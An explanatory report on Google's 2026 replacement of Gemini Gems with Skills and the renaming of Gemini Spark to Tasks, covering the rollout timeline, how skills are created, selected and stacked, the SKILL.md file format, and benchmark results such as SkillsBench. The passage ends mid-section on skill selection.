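# Gemini's change from Gems to Skills and from Spark to Tasks

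## What Google changed, and what Gems and Spark were

In autumn 2026 Google changed how people customize and delegate work to the Gemini app, its AI assistant for the web, phones and computers. Gems are customized versions of Gemini that each keep their own chats. Google began replacing them with Skills, which are saved instructions that a user can apply in any chat. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for carrying out jobs on a user's behalf, became Tasks in Gemini. A new Customize menu put skills and connected apps on one page.

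Google introduced the changes over about seven weeks and has not finished replacing Gems. By early December 2026, skills were working in ordinary chats and Google was calling its agent Tasks. But businesses can keep using Gems until March 2027 and schools until June 2027, according to the timetable in *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* (McNeal, 2026).

### The basic terms

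A Gem is a version of Gemini with saved instructions, optional reference files and its own chat. Someone learning Spanish might keep a Gem that acts as a conversation partner and corrects mistakes. A skill also stores instructions and optional files, but it has no chat of its own, and Gemini applies it wherever the user is working. *Google just replaced Gemini Gems with Skills* (Pathak, 2026) describes making a skill that checks drafts for errors. The writer pastes an article into a chat and calls the skill, which returns a list of errors to fix.

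An agent is an AI system that carries out a job in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Tasks in Gemini is an agent, and a task, in lower case, is one goal that a user gives it. Josh Woodward, Google's vice president for Gemini, used Tasks to phone local car dealerships and book a service for the family minivan, according to Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026). A schedule starts a task at a set time or when an event occurs. For example, a user might schedule a summary of new email and the day's appointments for every morning.

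A connected app is a Google or third-party service that the user has allowed Gemini to read from or act in. A user who connects OpenTable, for example, can ask Gemini to reserve a restaurant table. Users find and manage connected apps and skills in the Customize menu, where they can link a Dropbox account or pick up a ready-made skill for preparing meetings. Google Workspace is the suite of Gmail, Docs, Drive and other apps that Google sells to businesses and schools, with controls for their administrators.

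### How a Gem worked

To make a Gem, a user gave it a name and described its role, style and aims. The Gem kept these instructions, so a person who wanted every report summarized in the same format didn't have to explain that format each time. It could also draw on files the user had uploaded, such as a CV for a Gem that helped with job applications. People who did not want to write instructions could use ready-made Gems. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini Gems just got an upgrade* mentions a writing partner, an editor and a career coach among them.

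Users did all of this in a separate part of the app. In the layout that 9to5Google (2024) described, the user opened a "Gem manager" from the account menu and chose a Gem from one of three tabs: all Gems, the user's own, or Google's. The Gem opened with a description and a row of examples. Its instructions applied only to the conversation that followed, so a question typed into an ordinary chat was answered without them, even if the user had built a Gem for that kind of question.

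Google introduced Gems in mid-2024 as "custom versions of Gemini" (Li, 2026, *Gemini app replacing Gems with skills in November*). They became available on the web at the end of August 2024 and in the Android and iPhone apps in September. Google later extended them to free accounts, and in July 2025 it added them to the side panels of Workspace apps. From September 18, 2025, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026), users could share Gems much as they would share a Google Doc. On December 16, 2025, Google added experimental Gems from Google Labs, its home for early products. These were more like small apps than chatbots. One, Recipe Genie, turned leftovers into meal ideas, and users could alter it or build their own from scratch.

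Google was still extending Gems on April 22, 2026, when it connected them to Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated flows across Workspace apps (Google, 2026). A new step called "Ask a Gem" let a flow send a prompt to one of the user's private Gems, for example to write a summary. The step worked with Gems whose reference files came from Google Drive, but Gems that used Google Photos or other file types did not appear in Studio. For businesses, the step is due to stop working on March 1, 2027.

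### Gemini Spark

Google launched Gemini Spark on May 19, 2026 and described it as a personal agent that works around the clock. Trusted testers got it that day, and Google planned to release a test version within weeks to adults in the United States who subscribed to AI Ultra, its top consumer plan, which then started at $100 a month. Users opened Spark from a tab in the app's menu, gave it a goal and left it to work. In November 2025, Google had released an experimental tool called Gemini Agent, also for Ultra subscribers, that split a job into smaller steps and browsed the web to complete them. Google said that from June 30 the Mac version of Spark could also organize folders and build documents from material stored on the user's computer. Over the summer, Google opened Spark to more countries and to a cheaper plan.

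Skills in the Gemini app began as part of Spark, Google's paid agent. By mid-July, new users could ask Spark to help them set up a first skill and a first task, according to the copies of Google's announcements in Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This explains why the two changes came so close together. When Google moved skills into ordinary chats, it replaced Gems, which were free, with a feature from its paid agent.

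### The order of the announcements

The first reports were leaks. On August 10 Android Authority's *Google could kill this useful and free Gemini feature* (2026) reported that Gems might end on October 20 and that their users might have to move to Spark's skills, which then required a subscription. In September Android Authority found different dates in unreleased text inside the Google app. According to that text, nobody would be able to create or edit Gems from October 13, and Gems would automatically become skills on November 17. Google then began warning users with a banner in the Gem manager.

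On September 30, Google made skills available in Gemini chats worldwide to people aged 18 and over. It also planned to end Gems, and its announcement, *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks* (Tokuno, 2026), said that skills "will be replacing gems". *Google details Gems to skills migration, including free access* (Li, 2026) reported that free accounts would get skills too, which settled the worry from August about free access.

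Google gave Workspace customers a timetable the same day. Skills would start rolling out to Workspace apps on October 5 and to the Gemini app on October 13, and both rollouts would finish by mid-November. On November 17, Gems would move to the Gemini app's Settings panel, where people could still create, edit and use them. This was less restrictive than the plan in the leaked text, which would have stopped people from creating new Gems in October.

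One of these dates slipped. On October 14, *Gemini Skills rollout has hit a speed bump for some users* (Mehta, 2026) reported that Google had put skills for Workspace users on hold, with no new date, to make the rollout "safe and reliable". Google's weekly summaries for Workspace customers, reproduced in Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026), suggest a narrower delay. In the October 16 summary, Google announced that skills were starting to reach the Gemini app, as planned. It did not announce them for Workspace apps and Workspace Studio until the November 13 summary. So the hold seems to have applied to skills inside Gmail, Docs and the other Workspace apps, and it delayed them by about five weeks.

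Google introduced the agent's new name in stages. On October 12, Li (2026) reported in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that two new buttons, "Chat" and "Task", had appeared above the text box, and that "Task" was Spark. Two days later Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, confirmed the change on iPhone and Android but had not yet seen it on the web. A version tested in September had used "Assign" instead of "Task". The notice inside the app still included the phrase "a new home for Spark", so by mid-October the button had been renamed but the product had not.

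Google announced the Customize menu twice while it was still being released. The consumer release note of October 13 covers all tiers of user, on the web, phones and desktop apps. On October 21, Google warned on the Workspace blog that the menu might take up to 15 days to reach everyone. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini is getting a new place to manage apps and skills*, already had it on the web that day.

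On October 20, *Google troca Gems por Skills e transforma o Spark em Tasks* (Fraga, 2026) presented the end of Gems, the renaming of Spark and the new ways to customize the app as a single change. That is a fair reading of where the app was heading, but Google's release notes list these changes under separate dates. The October 13 note covers the Customize menu but not the renaming.

The name Tasks in Gemini was in full use by November 17, when Google released the agent for free. Technopolis News records "Task Mode" as a name used between Spark and Tasks. On November 18, Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026) reported that Spark was now Tasks and was free in the United States. Google's own list of countries with free access also included India, Canada, Australia, Japan and Korea.

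### The reasons for the change

Google's stated reason for skills, in a September 30 note that Releasebot copied, is that it wanted people to "spend less time prompting and more time doing". That reason applies to any saved instructions, including Gems. Android Authority likewise wrote in September that both features teach the assistant how to handle a recurring job the way its user prefers. Skills differ from Gems in where the instructions apply. Gemini can use a skill in whatever chat is open, and it can combine several, so that one supplies a writing style and another a company's brand rules.

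Journalists were blunter about the problems with Gems. Pathak called them silos because a Gem could help with a repeated job only after the user found it in the sidebar and opened it, and it was easy to forget it was there. Pathak added that current models can handle a lot of text at once, so people now tend to keep a whole project in one chat, and switching to a Gem means leaving that material behind. Mehta likewise wrote that Gems had forced people into an isolated environment.

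This explanation is convincing about the design but weaker about what Google knew, since Pathak's evidence is personal experience and neither journalist gives figures for how many people used Gems or gave up on them. Google's conduct does not suggest that it had long seen the separate chat as a mistake. The Labs Gems of December 2025 took the idea of a small, self-contained app further, and the Workspace Studio step came less than four months before the first leak. The separation was probably useful for some purposes, such as a language partner that stays in character and has its own history of past lessons.

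Google gave much the same reason for the agent in November as it had in May, which was to turn Gemini from an assistant that answers questions into one that takes action. That explains why Google built the agent but not why it changed the name. Kerns read the October redesign as an effort to play down the Spark brand. In a notice in the app, Google told users they could now keep track of tasks among their chats, which suggests a practical motive. Spark had been behind a tab and Gems behind a manager, and Google moved both to the place where people already type. This fits Google's reason for the Customize menu, which was that users would have less switching to do with apps and skills available in a single conversation.

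### Older products with similar names

Tasks in Gemini, an agent that does things for users, shares its name with Google Tasks, an older to-do app in which people list things they mean to do themselves. The agent has been able to connect to a user's content in Google Tasks since June 29, 2026, when it was still called Spark, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Google also announced in October that Google Meet could export action items after a meeting to Google Tasks, which adds them to the to-do list but does not start the agent.

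Google Skills is a training site that offers courses on Google's products. It is separate from Gemini's skills, which are saved instructions. Both names appear in the menus around *About the transition from Gems to skills*, Google's help page for Workspace administrators. That page is listed under "Skills and Gems", and the training site is under a heading for training.

Skills in Chrome is more closely related. Ismail (2026) introduced it on April 14, 2026, in *Turn your best AI prompts into one-click tools in Chrome*, as a way to save a prompt and run it again on another page with one click. The example was a prompt asking for ingredient substitutions to make a recipe vegan, which people had been retyping on every recipe page. Eight days later, Google brought Gems to Workspace Studio, so for a time that spring it was promoting both "Skills" and "Gems" as names for saved instructions.

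## How a skill works in a Gemini chat

A skill in the Gemini app has a name, a description, instructions and any reference files the user adds. The user types the name to call the skill. The description covers what the skill does and when Gemini should use it, and the instructions cover how to do the job. The files hold material for Gemini to consult, such as a price list or a calendar.

Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help page from before the agent was renamed, says that a skill teaches Gemini how to do a specific task and which tools to use. For example, a skill for preparing meetings can direct Gemini to check the user's calendar and email.

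### Making a skill

The easiest way to make a skill is to ask Gemini to write one in an ordinary chat. Google's product page *Meet Tasks in Gemini* gives the example "Create a skill that formats my weekly status reports". When Pathak asked for a proofreading skill this way, Gemini named it "draft-proofreader" and wrote fuller instructions than the request had contained. That saves typing, but the details it adds are guesses, so it makes sense to read the instructions before relying on the skill and check that they include any specific preferences. Pathak, for example, wanted a skill that only pointed out mistakes, because an AI model that corrects typos may introduce new errors.

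People who care about the exact wording can write a skill by hand. Pathak did this under Settings, then Skills, then "Create Manually", where a form has fields for the name, description and instructions. The name can't contain spaces, so people join its words with hyphens.

Users can also upload a skill as a .md text file, a format many other AI agents also use. Google offers several ready-made skills on its product page, some inside Gemini and some as files to download and import. One drafts invoices, one turns any recipe vegan and one makes 3D design files from ordinary photos.

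Unlike a skill that a user writes, the ready-made skill match-my-writing-style takes its directions from the user's past writing in Workspace apps, which Gemini uses to build what Google calls a "custom voice card". Google does not explain on the page that uses this term what a voice card contains or whether the user can correct it. This could matter to someone who wants help with friendly emails but whose Workspace files are mostly formal reports.

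Users can edit their skills in the skills manager in Settings, and Pathak notes that they can change a name Gemini picked. They can also switch a skill off without deleting it. In August, Android Authority's *You might soon be able to create Gemini Spark skills* (2026) described unreleased code for a page that listed active and inactive skills separately. When skills still belonged to Spark, Google turned off subscribers' skills if they cancelled their subscription, but didn't delete them. In Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for companies, a new skill is on from the start, according to Google's *Create and manage skills*.

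### How Gemini decides which skill to use

The most reliable way to run a skill is to call it by name. The user types a slash and the skill's name in the main text box, adds any further request, and sends the message. Typing only a slash brings up a list of all the user's skills. Li and Pathak both describe the slash, but on its product page Google writes skill names with an @ sign, as in "@prep-for-meetings", which it also uses for connected apps such as Dropbox.

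Gemini can also apply a skill that the user hasn't named, but Google says little about how this works. On the product page, it writes that Gemini can start the right workflow "based on your ask" and, elsewhere on the page, "based on the context of your project". The Spark help page has a similar line about using a skill when it is relevant to a task.

Learn Prompting's *Gemini Can Now Work While Your Laptop Is Off* describes how the agent, Spark, uses skills. Spark first reads only the name and description of each skill, then reads and follows the full instructions if the skill seems to fit the job. This saves space, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and someone with thirty skills will usually need one or two. Ordinary chats probably work the same way, since they use the same kind of skill, but Google does not confirm this on its product page.

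If that is right, Gemini could ignore a skill with excellent instructions because its description is vague. Learn Prompting passes on Google's advice to name a skill for what it does, not what it is. *8 Tips for Writing Agent Skills*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent will use a skill with a very broad description on every request. It contrasts "Helps with documents" with a description that names the file type and the jobs, such as tracked changes and comments. The guide reports improvements of 50% from better descriptions alone. That figure comes from one developer's experience with agents in general, so it suggests that descriptions matter but isn't an estimate for the Gemini app.

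Google's product page does not explain how close a match has to be, which skill Gemini picks when two descriptions fit, or whether Gemini asks first. It also gives no figures for how often the matching goes wrong.

Gemini may fail to match a request to a skill, or may match it to the wrong one. If no skill runs, the user presumably gets an ordinary answer without the saved instructions. This is easy to miss when the answer is otherwise good, such as a well-written report in the wrong format. If the wrong skill runs, its instructions shape the answer, so a user who asks for a quick summary might get a formal brief. In the agent, Gemini is meant to show which skills it used for a task, so a user can spot the mistake there. Google does not describe anything similar for chats on its product page. After either failure, the user can repeat the request and name the right skill. If the problem keeps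 happening, the lasting fix is to rewrite the skill's description or switch off the skill that interferes.

### Using several skills together

Google calls using two or more skills in one request "stacking." Its example pairs a writing-style skill with a brand-guidelines skill. If a shop owner used both for a product announcement, the style skill might require short sentences and no exclamation marks, while the brand skill might specify how to spell product names and forbid certain claims. Both sets of instructions would apply to the same text without conflict because they cover different things.

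Skills can also divide up a job. Google's example on the Spark help page is a travel-booking skill that rebooks a hotel room and an email-writing skill that supplies the confirmation. Pathak suggests a longer chain for a research project, in which one skill gathers material, another turns it into a digest in the user's own style and a third emails the digest to colleagues. Pathak offers this as an idea, not as something tried. A chain like this saves the most work, but it carries mistakes forward. If the first skill collects a wrong figure, the second will put it in the digest and the third will send it to the team, so it would be wise to read the digest before it is emailed.

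### An example: a weekly newsletter

The following example is invented. The results it describes are what the instructions call for, and they do not come from a test of Gemini. A member of an amateur choir writes its newsletter every Friday and makes this skill:

> Name: choir-newsletter
>
> Description: Writes the choir's weekly email newsletter from notes in the chat. Use when the user asks for the newsletter or for this week's choir news.
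>
> Instructions: Use only the notes in this chat and the attached season calendar. Start with any change to a rehearsal. Then write three short items, each with its own heading. End with the dates for the next two weeks. Keep the whole newsletter under 250 words. If a name, date or place is missing, ask for it before writing.
>
> File: season calendar

The useful lines in the instructions are the ones about this choir. *8 Tips for Writing Agent Skills* recommends leaving out what a model has already learned, and the instructions contain no definition of a newsletter or request for good grammar.

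During the week, the member collects notes in one chat. Tuesday's rehearsal has moved to Wednesday, the choir has sold 140 of 200 concert tickets, a new pianist is starting, and the librarian wants old scores back. On Friday, the member types "/choir-newsletter" in that chat. If Gemini follows the skill, it first asks for the pianist's name, which isn't in the notes. It then writes a newsletter that opens with the rehearsal change, covers the tickets, the pianist and the scores, and ends with dates from the calendar.

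The member could also leave out the command and write "Do this week's choir news". That is close to the wording of the skill's description, which makes Gemini more likely to pick the skill. "Turn this into something for the members" is riskier because it mentions neither a newsletter nor choir news. Gemini might still pick the skill based on the rest of the chat. If it didn't, the member would probably get a decent summary without the dates at the end or the question about the pianist.

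Suppose the member has a second skill, "warm-letters", for a friendlier tone. It requires a personal detail and at least 120 words for each item. Three items would take at least 360 words, but the first skill requires the whole newsletter to be under 250, so Gemini can't follow both rules. It might stay under 250 words, write 360 or more, or settle on about 300, which would break both.

On its product page, Google describes stacking as seamless but does not explain how Gemini handles conflicting instructions, including whether the skill named first takes priority or whether Gemini points out the conflict. The member can add "keep it under 250 words" to the request for one newsletter, but this works only if Gemini gives the request more weight than the second skill. A better solution is to remove the word count from "warm-letters", so that one skill controls length and the other controls tone.

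The same two skills also conflict in a less obvious way, because the newsletter skill limits Gemini to the notes while the tone skill requires a personal detail for every item. If the notes contain none, Gemini can leave the details out, ask for them or make them up. Invented details would be worse than a newsletter of the wrong length, since the members might believe them. The member using the two skills can find this conflict by reading them side by side. Conflicts with match-my-writing-style are harder to find because the user did not write its directions. If someone's past emails are long, the voice card could lead Gemini to lengthen a newsletter meant to be short, even with no visible rule about word counts.

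### The same newsletter with a Gem

To do this job with a Gem, the member would open the Gems page, create a Gem, paste in the same instructions and add the season calendar to the Knowledge section. Google's *Use Gems in Gemini Apps* describes a preview box beside the form, where the member could try the instructions on last week's notes and adjust them before saving. Setting up a Gem therefore takes about as much work as writing a skill by hand.

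Because the Gem works in its own chat, each Friday the member has to click "Explore Gems", pick the newsletter Gem, and copy in the notes from another chat. If a question about ticket sales comes up later, the answer may be in the first chat. With the skill, the notes, the newsletter and any later questions all stay in one chat. This saves perhaps a minute a week, but it saves more for someone who repeats the step many times a day or has a long chat full of background to copy.

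In a long shared chat, though, the choir member's notes might be mixed with remarks about a dentist's appointment and a draft complaint to the landlord. The skill's instructions limit Gemini to "the notes in this chat", so Gemini has to work out which messages count as notes. A Gem's new chat contains only what the member pastes into it, so it is better for jobs where unrelated material could do harm.

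Gems are also better suited to keeping up a persona, such as a language partner, because their instructions apply to the whole conversation. A skill can include a persona too, and a user could call the skill at the start of a chat. But Google's product page describes skills as tools for repeated jobs and does not explain how long their instructions apply after the first answer. This hardly matters for the newsletter, since the job ends when the text is ready.

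Both versions can use the season calendar. With a Gem, Google says a file added from Google Drive stays current, so if the choir secretary changes a concert date, the Gem uses the new one. The member has to connect Workspace to Gemini and leave the Keep Activity setting on. Skills can also use Drive files. Google says Gemini can consult a skill's files each time the skill runs, but doesn't say on that page whether it always uses the latest version of a Drive file. Until the member has confirmed that it does, it would be sensible to compare the newsletter's dates with the calendar.

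A Gem has a single set of instructions, so the member would have to write the rules for the friendlier tone and for the content together. The 250-word limit and the requirement of 120 words per item would then be a few lines apart, and a careful writer would notice the conflict. But the tone rules would work only in that Gem. To use them for letters to sponsors, the member would have to copy them into another Gem and update both copies after every change. A separate tone skill avoids the copying, but the member may not notice a conflict until the two skills run together.

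### What early users reported

Pathak has used skills and writes favourably about them, preferring them to Gemini's memory, which stores facts about a user for later chats. Pathak had kept personal preferences in memory and depended on Gemini to recall the right ones, whereas a skill attaches the instructions to the job. Pathak uses skills for brainstorming and for routine work such as writing search descriptions for articles, but not for writing the articles themselves.

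This is useful but limited evidence that the basic feature works. When the user calls the proofreader with a slash, they have already chosen the skill, so this does not test whether Gemini picks the right skill unprompted or handles a conflict between two of them. Keeping a whole project in one chat, as Pathak prefers, suits a writer who moves between research, drafts and headlines on the same subject, but it may suit other people less.

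Gem users might miss having a separate chat for each subject. An Android Authority writer regularly used three Gems, for studying Spanish, learning to code and making music. The writer told each one how much experience they had, how they wanted to use what they were learning, and which ways of learning had worked for them before. Separate chats suited this writer because a music lesson gains little from a conversation about Spanish verbs. A skill could store the same background, but the user would have to keep the lessons apart by starting a new chat for each subject and finding it again later.

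The clearest early complaint was about access. On September 29, the day before Google's announcement, *Gemini Skills are expanding to free accounts* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that a Google support page already listed skills as available to anyone 18 or older with a personal account, but Gangwar's free account still showed only Gems. Gangwar suggested that Google was releasing the feature in phases, and was otherwise pleased that people would not have to pay to keep using their saved instructions.

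### Limits at launch and by late November

When skills reached ordinary chats, they lacked some of Gems' features. Google promised to add the main ones and has delivered at least part of that. The table compares Gems with skills in personal accounts, using the September support page that Gangwar described and the product page that Google updated after the agent's free release in November.

| | Gems | Skills in late September | Skills by late November |
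|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Files from Google Drive | Yes | Promised | Yes |
| Files from notebooks | Yes | Promised | Not mentioned by Google |
| Sharing with other people | Yes | Promised | Not mentioned by Google |

The age limit on skills excludes some teenagers who could make Gems. Google's *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* sets the minimum age for personal accounts at 13, or the applicable age in the user's country. A 15-year-old could therefore build a Gem to practise French but can't make a skill for it. Google's *Allow people to use skills in Studio and Gemini in Workspace* describes the same restriction in Workspace Studio, where users whom a school or business has marked as under 18 can't create or share skills.

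Sharing a Gem is most useful to groups. For example, three members of the choir could take turns writing the newsletter from the same instructions. The owner of a Gem can give particular people access, or send a link to people who already have it. According to Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps*, sharing is limited to Gems whose files come from the user's device or Drive, and anyone with permission to edit can change or delete the instructions and files.

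Skills made in Workspace Studio can already be shared, since administrators can track how people in their organization create, edit, share and run them. These skills also work in Gemini in the Workspace apps. It is less clear whether personal accounts can share skills, because Google promised sharing in September but does not list it among the features on its November product page. Without that feature, the choir member could save the skill's text as an .md file and send it to the others, who would each upload it. Each would then have a separate copy, so if one person changed the word limit, the other copies would keep the old one.

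Google accepts an .md file for the skill itself. For reference files, it tells users to upload "source files" or connect to Drive, but its product page does not list the accepted formats. A person who depends on a large spreadsheet or a scanned document should test that file before building a routine around it. Google's September list of planned additions also included files from notebooks, which people use to collect material for a project in Gemini.

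Phone support for skills has improved since the summer. In early August, when skills still belonged to Spark, people needed a computer to create or edit them fully. The code that Android Authority found in the Google app pointed to an Android skills page where people could make a skill through a guided conversation or by hand, though such code doesn't guarantee a release. In October, Google brought the Customize menu to phones, and people can find and manage their skills there.

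## The skill file format, and what tests show

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced skills for AI agents in October 2025. Other AI companies quickly adopted them, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The format, called Agent Skills, is now open, so people can write a skill once and use it with agents from several companies. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2 million skills in spring 2026, up from about 37,000 in January. The count excludes duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct skills is probably lower.

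### What a skill file contains

In this format a skill is a folder, and the only file it must contain is SKILL.md. The ending .md stands for Markdown, a simple way to mark headings and lists in plain text. The file opens with the skill's name and description between two lines of dashes, and the instructions follow. Written this way, the choir newsletter skill from the previous section would look like this:

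```
---
name: choir-newsletter
description: Writes the choir's weekly email newsletter from notes in the chat. Use when the user asks for the newsletter or for this week's choir news.
---

# Choir newsletter

1. Use only the notes in this chat and the dates in references/season-calendar.md.
2. Start with any change to a rehearsal.
3. Write three short items, each with its own heading.
4. End with the dates for the next two weeks.
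5. Keep the whole newsletter under 250 words.
6. If a name, date or place is missing, ask for it before writing.
```

The folder can also hold reference documents, templates and scripts, which are short programs. The choir member could add a script that counts the words in the finished newsletter, since a program counts more reliably than a language model.

### Staged loading

Like Spark, other agents that use this format read a skill's full instructions only if its name and description seem to fit the request. They open the reference documents and run the scripts in its folder only when the job requires them. Developers call this progressive disclosure. For the choir newsletter, the agent would read the six instructions and then open the calendar to find the dates.

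A rough calculation shows how much text this saves. It counts in tokens, the pieces of text that models process, which are about four characters long on average. The assumptions are:

- The user has 30 skills, and one of them fits the request.
- Each SKILL.md file is 1,200 tokens long, the median in the sample that Li and colleagues measured.
- Each name and description together take 36 tokens. This comes from a test by Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, in which a list of 1,000 skills took about 36,000 tokens.

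| Method | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Load every skill in full | 30 × 1,200 | 36,000 |
| Load in stages | 30 × 36 + 1,200 | 2,280 |

Under these assumptions, staged loading saves about 94% of the text. If the descriptions were much longer, at 256 tokens each, the total would be 8,880 tokens and the saving about 75%. But personal skills are often shorter than the ones in the sample. The newsletter file is only about 150 tokens, and with 30 skills of that size, staged loading would save about 3,300 tokens, which is little for a current model.

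### How Google uses the format

Google is most explicit about the format in Gemini Enterprise, its product for companies, where it says skills follow the "open skills standard". Employees can upload a single SKILL.md file or a ZIP archive of the whole folder, with up to 100 files and 100 MB. A name can have up to 64 characters, a description 1,024 and the instructions 500,000. The instruction limit is about 125,000 tokens, roughly a hundred times the median in the calculation above.

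The assistant in Gemini Enterprise can choose a skill from its description, or an employee can call one by name. The web app's editor makes only single-file skills, so anyone who wants to include a script has to build the folder elsewhere and upload it. According to Google Cloud's *Manage skills*, the feature is off until an administrator turns it on. Administrators can also require their approval before an owner shares a skill, and can suspend a skill that causes trouble.

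Google's tools for programmers use the same files. Gemini CLI is a coding agent that people run by typing commands. Its guide *Getting Started with Agent Skills* uses the example of a skill that checks whether a web service is responding properly. The skill's description includes the words "check", "test" and "audit" so that the agent will recognize a request for it. According to Google's *Overview of Android skills*, the skills Google publishes for building Android apps work with any agent the programmer chooses. Google also publishes skills for Firebase, its platform for running apps. Learners use these in Google's *How to use AI Agent Skills* to build a to-do list with user accounts and a database.

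Another collection teaches agents to write software that uses Gemini models. In March 2026 it had four skills, including one for apps with live audio and video, according to a copy of its introduction in Ecosyste.ms' *Gemini API skills* (2026). Google says the collection is not an officially supported product.

### The Gemini app

Google does not say whether skills in the consumer Gemini app follow the open standard in full, but they are probably close to it. The app accepts .md files, and the form that Pathak filled in has the same three parts as a SKILL.md file and the same ban on spaces in the name. Tokuno calls the app's skills "reusable custom instructions", the phrase Google also uses for Gemini Enterprise.

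A simple skill written for another agent will probably work in the Gemini app, or need only small changes. A skill that depends on scripts is less certain to work. Google gave Spark a remote computer that can run code, but does not say on Spark's help page whether that computer runs a skill's own scripts.

Google made reference files easier to add on November 17, when it began letting people attach up to 100 MB of files to a skill from Drive, Gemini Notebook, Google Photos or their own device (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills*). Files from Drive and Notebook stay up to date, so the newsletter skill would use the choir's latest calendar. The same update lets people share skills from the web app. Both features are rolling out to personal accounts and Workspace customers.

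Skills in the app don't support some file types as attachments, including compressed archives. In Gemini Enterprise, however, a ZIP archive is the normal way to upload a skill with several files.

### Skills in Chrome

The skills that Google added to Chrome in April 2026 are simpler. To make one, the user enters only a name and a prompt, according to Google's *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience*. The skill has no description to help Gemini decide when to use it, and the user starts it from a menu or by typing a slash.

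A Chrome skill works on the open web page and any other tabs the user selects, so it suits jobs such as comparing three laptops whose specifications are in separate tabs. A skill in the Gemini app works on the material in a chat and its attached files, so it is better for the choir newsletter. Ismail wrote that a saved Chrome skill is available on every desktop computer where the user is signed in to Chrome.

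People can move a prompt from Chrome to the Gemini app by hand, using Chrome's "Copy Instructions" command and pasting the text into a new skill. They would then need to write a description and perhaps replace phrases such as "this page" with something that makes sense in a chat.

### Google's test of its own skill

Google has tested one of its published skills for programmers. The skill addresses models' tendency to write code for outdated versions of Google's software kits, which arises because their training material stops at a certain date. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, gave models 117 requests for code that uses Gemini, first without the skill and then with it. For the first two models below, the results with the skill come from the introduction that Ecosyste.ms copied. For the third, The Decoder reported the results both with and without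 the skill.

| Model | Success without the skill | Success with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.8% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2% | 96.6% |

A success rate of 6.8% means that the model passed 8 of the 117 requests. The improvement is very large, but the test was narrow. In its introduction to the collection, Google describes the results as the share of "correct API code following best practices", but in the test that Schmid and McDonald describe, an answer failed if it used one of the old kits. The skill names the kit to use, so it gave the model the information that decided the score. Some of the benefit may also have come from Google's online documentation, because the skill pointed to it and the model had a tool for downloading it in the runs with the skill.

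The test shows that a skill can reliably give a model a fact it lacks. But Schmid and McDonald cite work by the software company Vercel in which instructions in an AGENTS.md file sometimes worked better than a skill. They also warn that users have to update skills by hand, so an outdated one could eventually do more harm than good.

### SkillsBench

The broadest test is SkillsBench, a set of 87 professional tasks in eight fields. Li and colleagues ran each task three times with skills and three times without, and used automatic checks to judge success. They tried 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and loads its skills. People with relevant experience wrote the skills, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a task.

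On average, skills raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination of model and harness (the software around the model) improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.0% to 60.8% in Google's own Gemini CLI. In OpenHands, it started slightly lower and reached only 52.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 7.1 points in OpenHands. The benefit therefore depends on both the model and the harness. The four harnesses tested did not include the Gemini app.

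The gains also varied by field. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but 12.6 in office work, the field closest to what most people do with a chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialized procedures that are rare in a model's training data. Models already know a lot about writing emails and reports, so a skill has less to add.

Short skills did better than long ones. Compact and standard-length skills raised success by 19.0 and 21.5 points respectively, while the most exhaustive documentation raised it by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained less than tasks with one to three, but these were different tasks and may have been harder for other reasons.

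Skills also lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In some of these cases, the skill prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or kept the agent from using a better method it would have chosen by itself.

The average gain probably overstates how much a typical skill would help with a typical job, because Li and colleagues used carefully reviewed skills and dropped candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They acknowledge that they did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so they can't rule out that some of the gain came from the added text alone.

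### Skills that models write for themselves

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before it started work. Success was 8.1 points lower than with no skills for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 points lower for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written. In other cases, writing them took effort away from the task, or the skills contained errors stated with confidence.

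*SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the tasks changed between versions, so the difference doesn't mean models have become worse at writing skills. Human-written skills gave almost the same benefit in both versions, a little over 16 points.

Skills also brought little benefit in *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test on investment tasks. In 97.7% of attempts, most models opened the skills they had written, but those skills rarely improved accuracy. The main problem was therefore probably the skills' content rather than a failure to open them.

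Other studies are more favorable. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that did better on one benchmark with skills it wrote itself than with none, and better still with skills written by humans. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) found that skills which models drew from records of earlier work helped on average, but the effect varied widely and some skills did harm. Neither a larger model nor convincing text reliably meant that a skill would help. The source of the skills' content may explain much of the disagreement between studies. A model that writes a skill before trying a job can only restate what it already knows, whereas a record of past attempts contains new information.

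These results are relevant to the skills Gemini writes when a user asks for one in a chat. The user's request usually contains information the model could not have known, such as the choir's 250-word limit, which is useful to save. The general advice Gemini adds is closer to what failed in these tests, and the user can often delete it without losing anything.

### Picking the right skill

Agents also have to identify which skills are relevant, and this gets harder as a collection grows. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant skills to SkillsBench tasks while keeping the relevant ones. The table gives the average for three models on 86 tasks.

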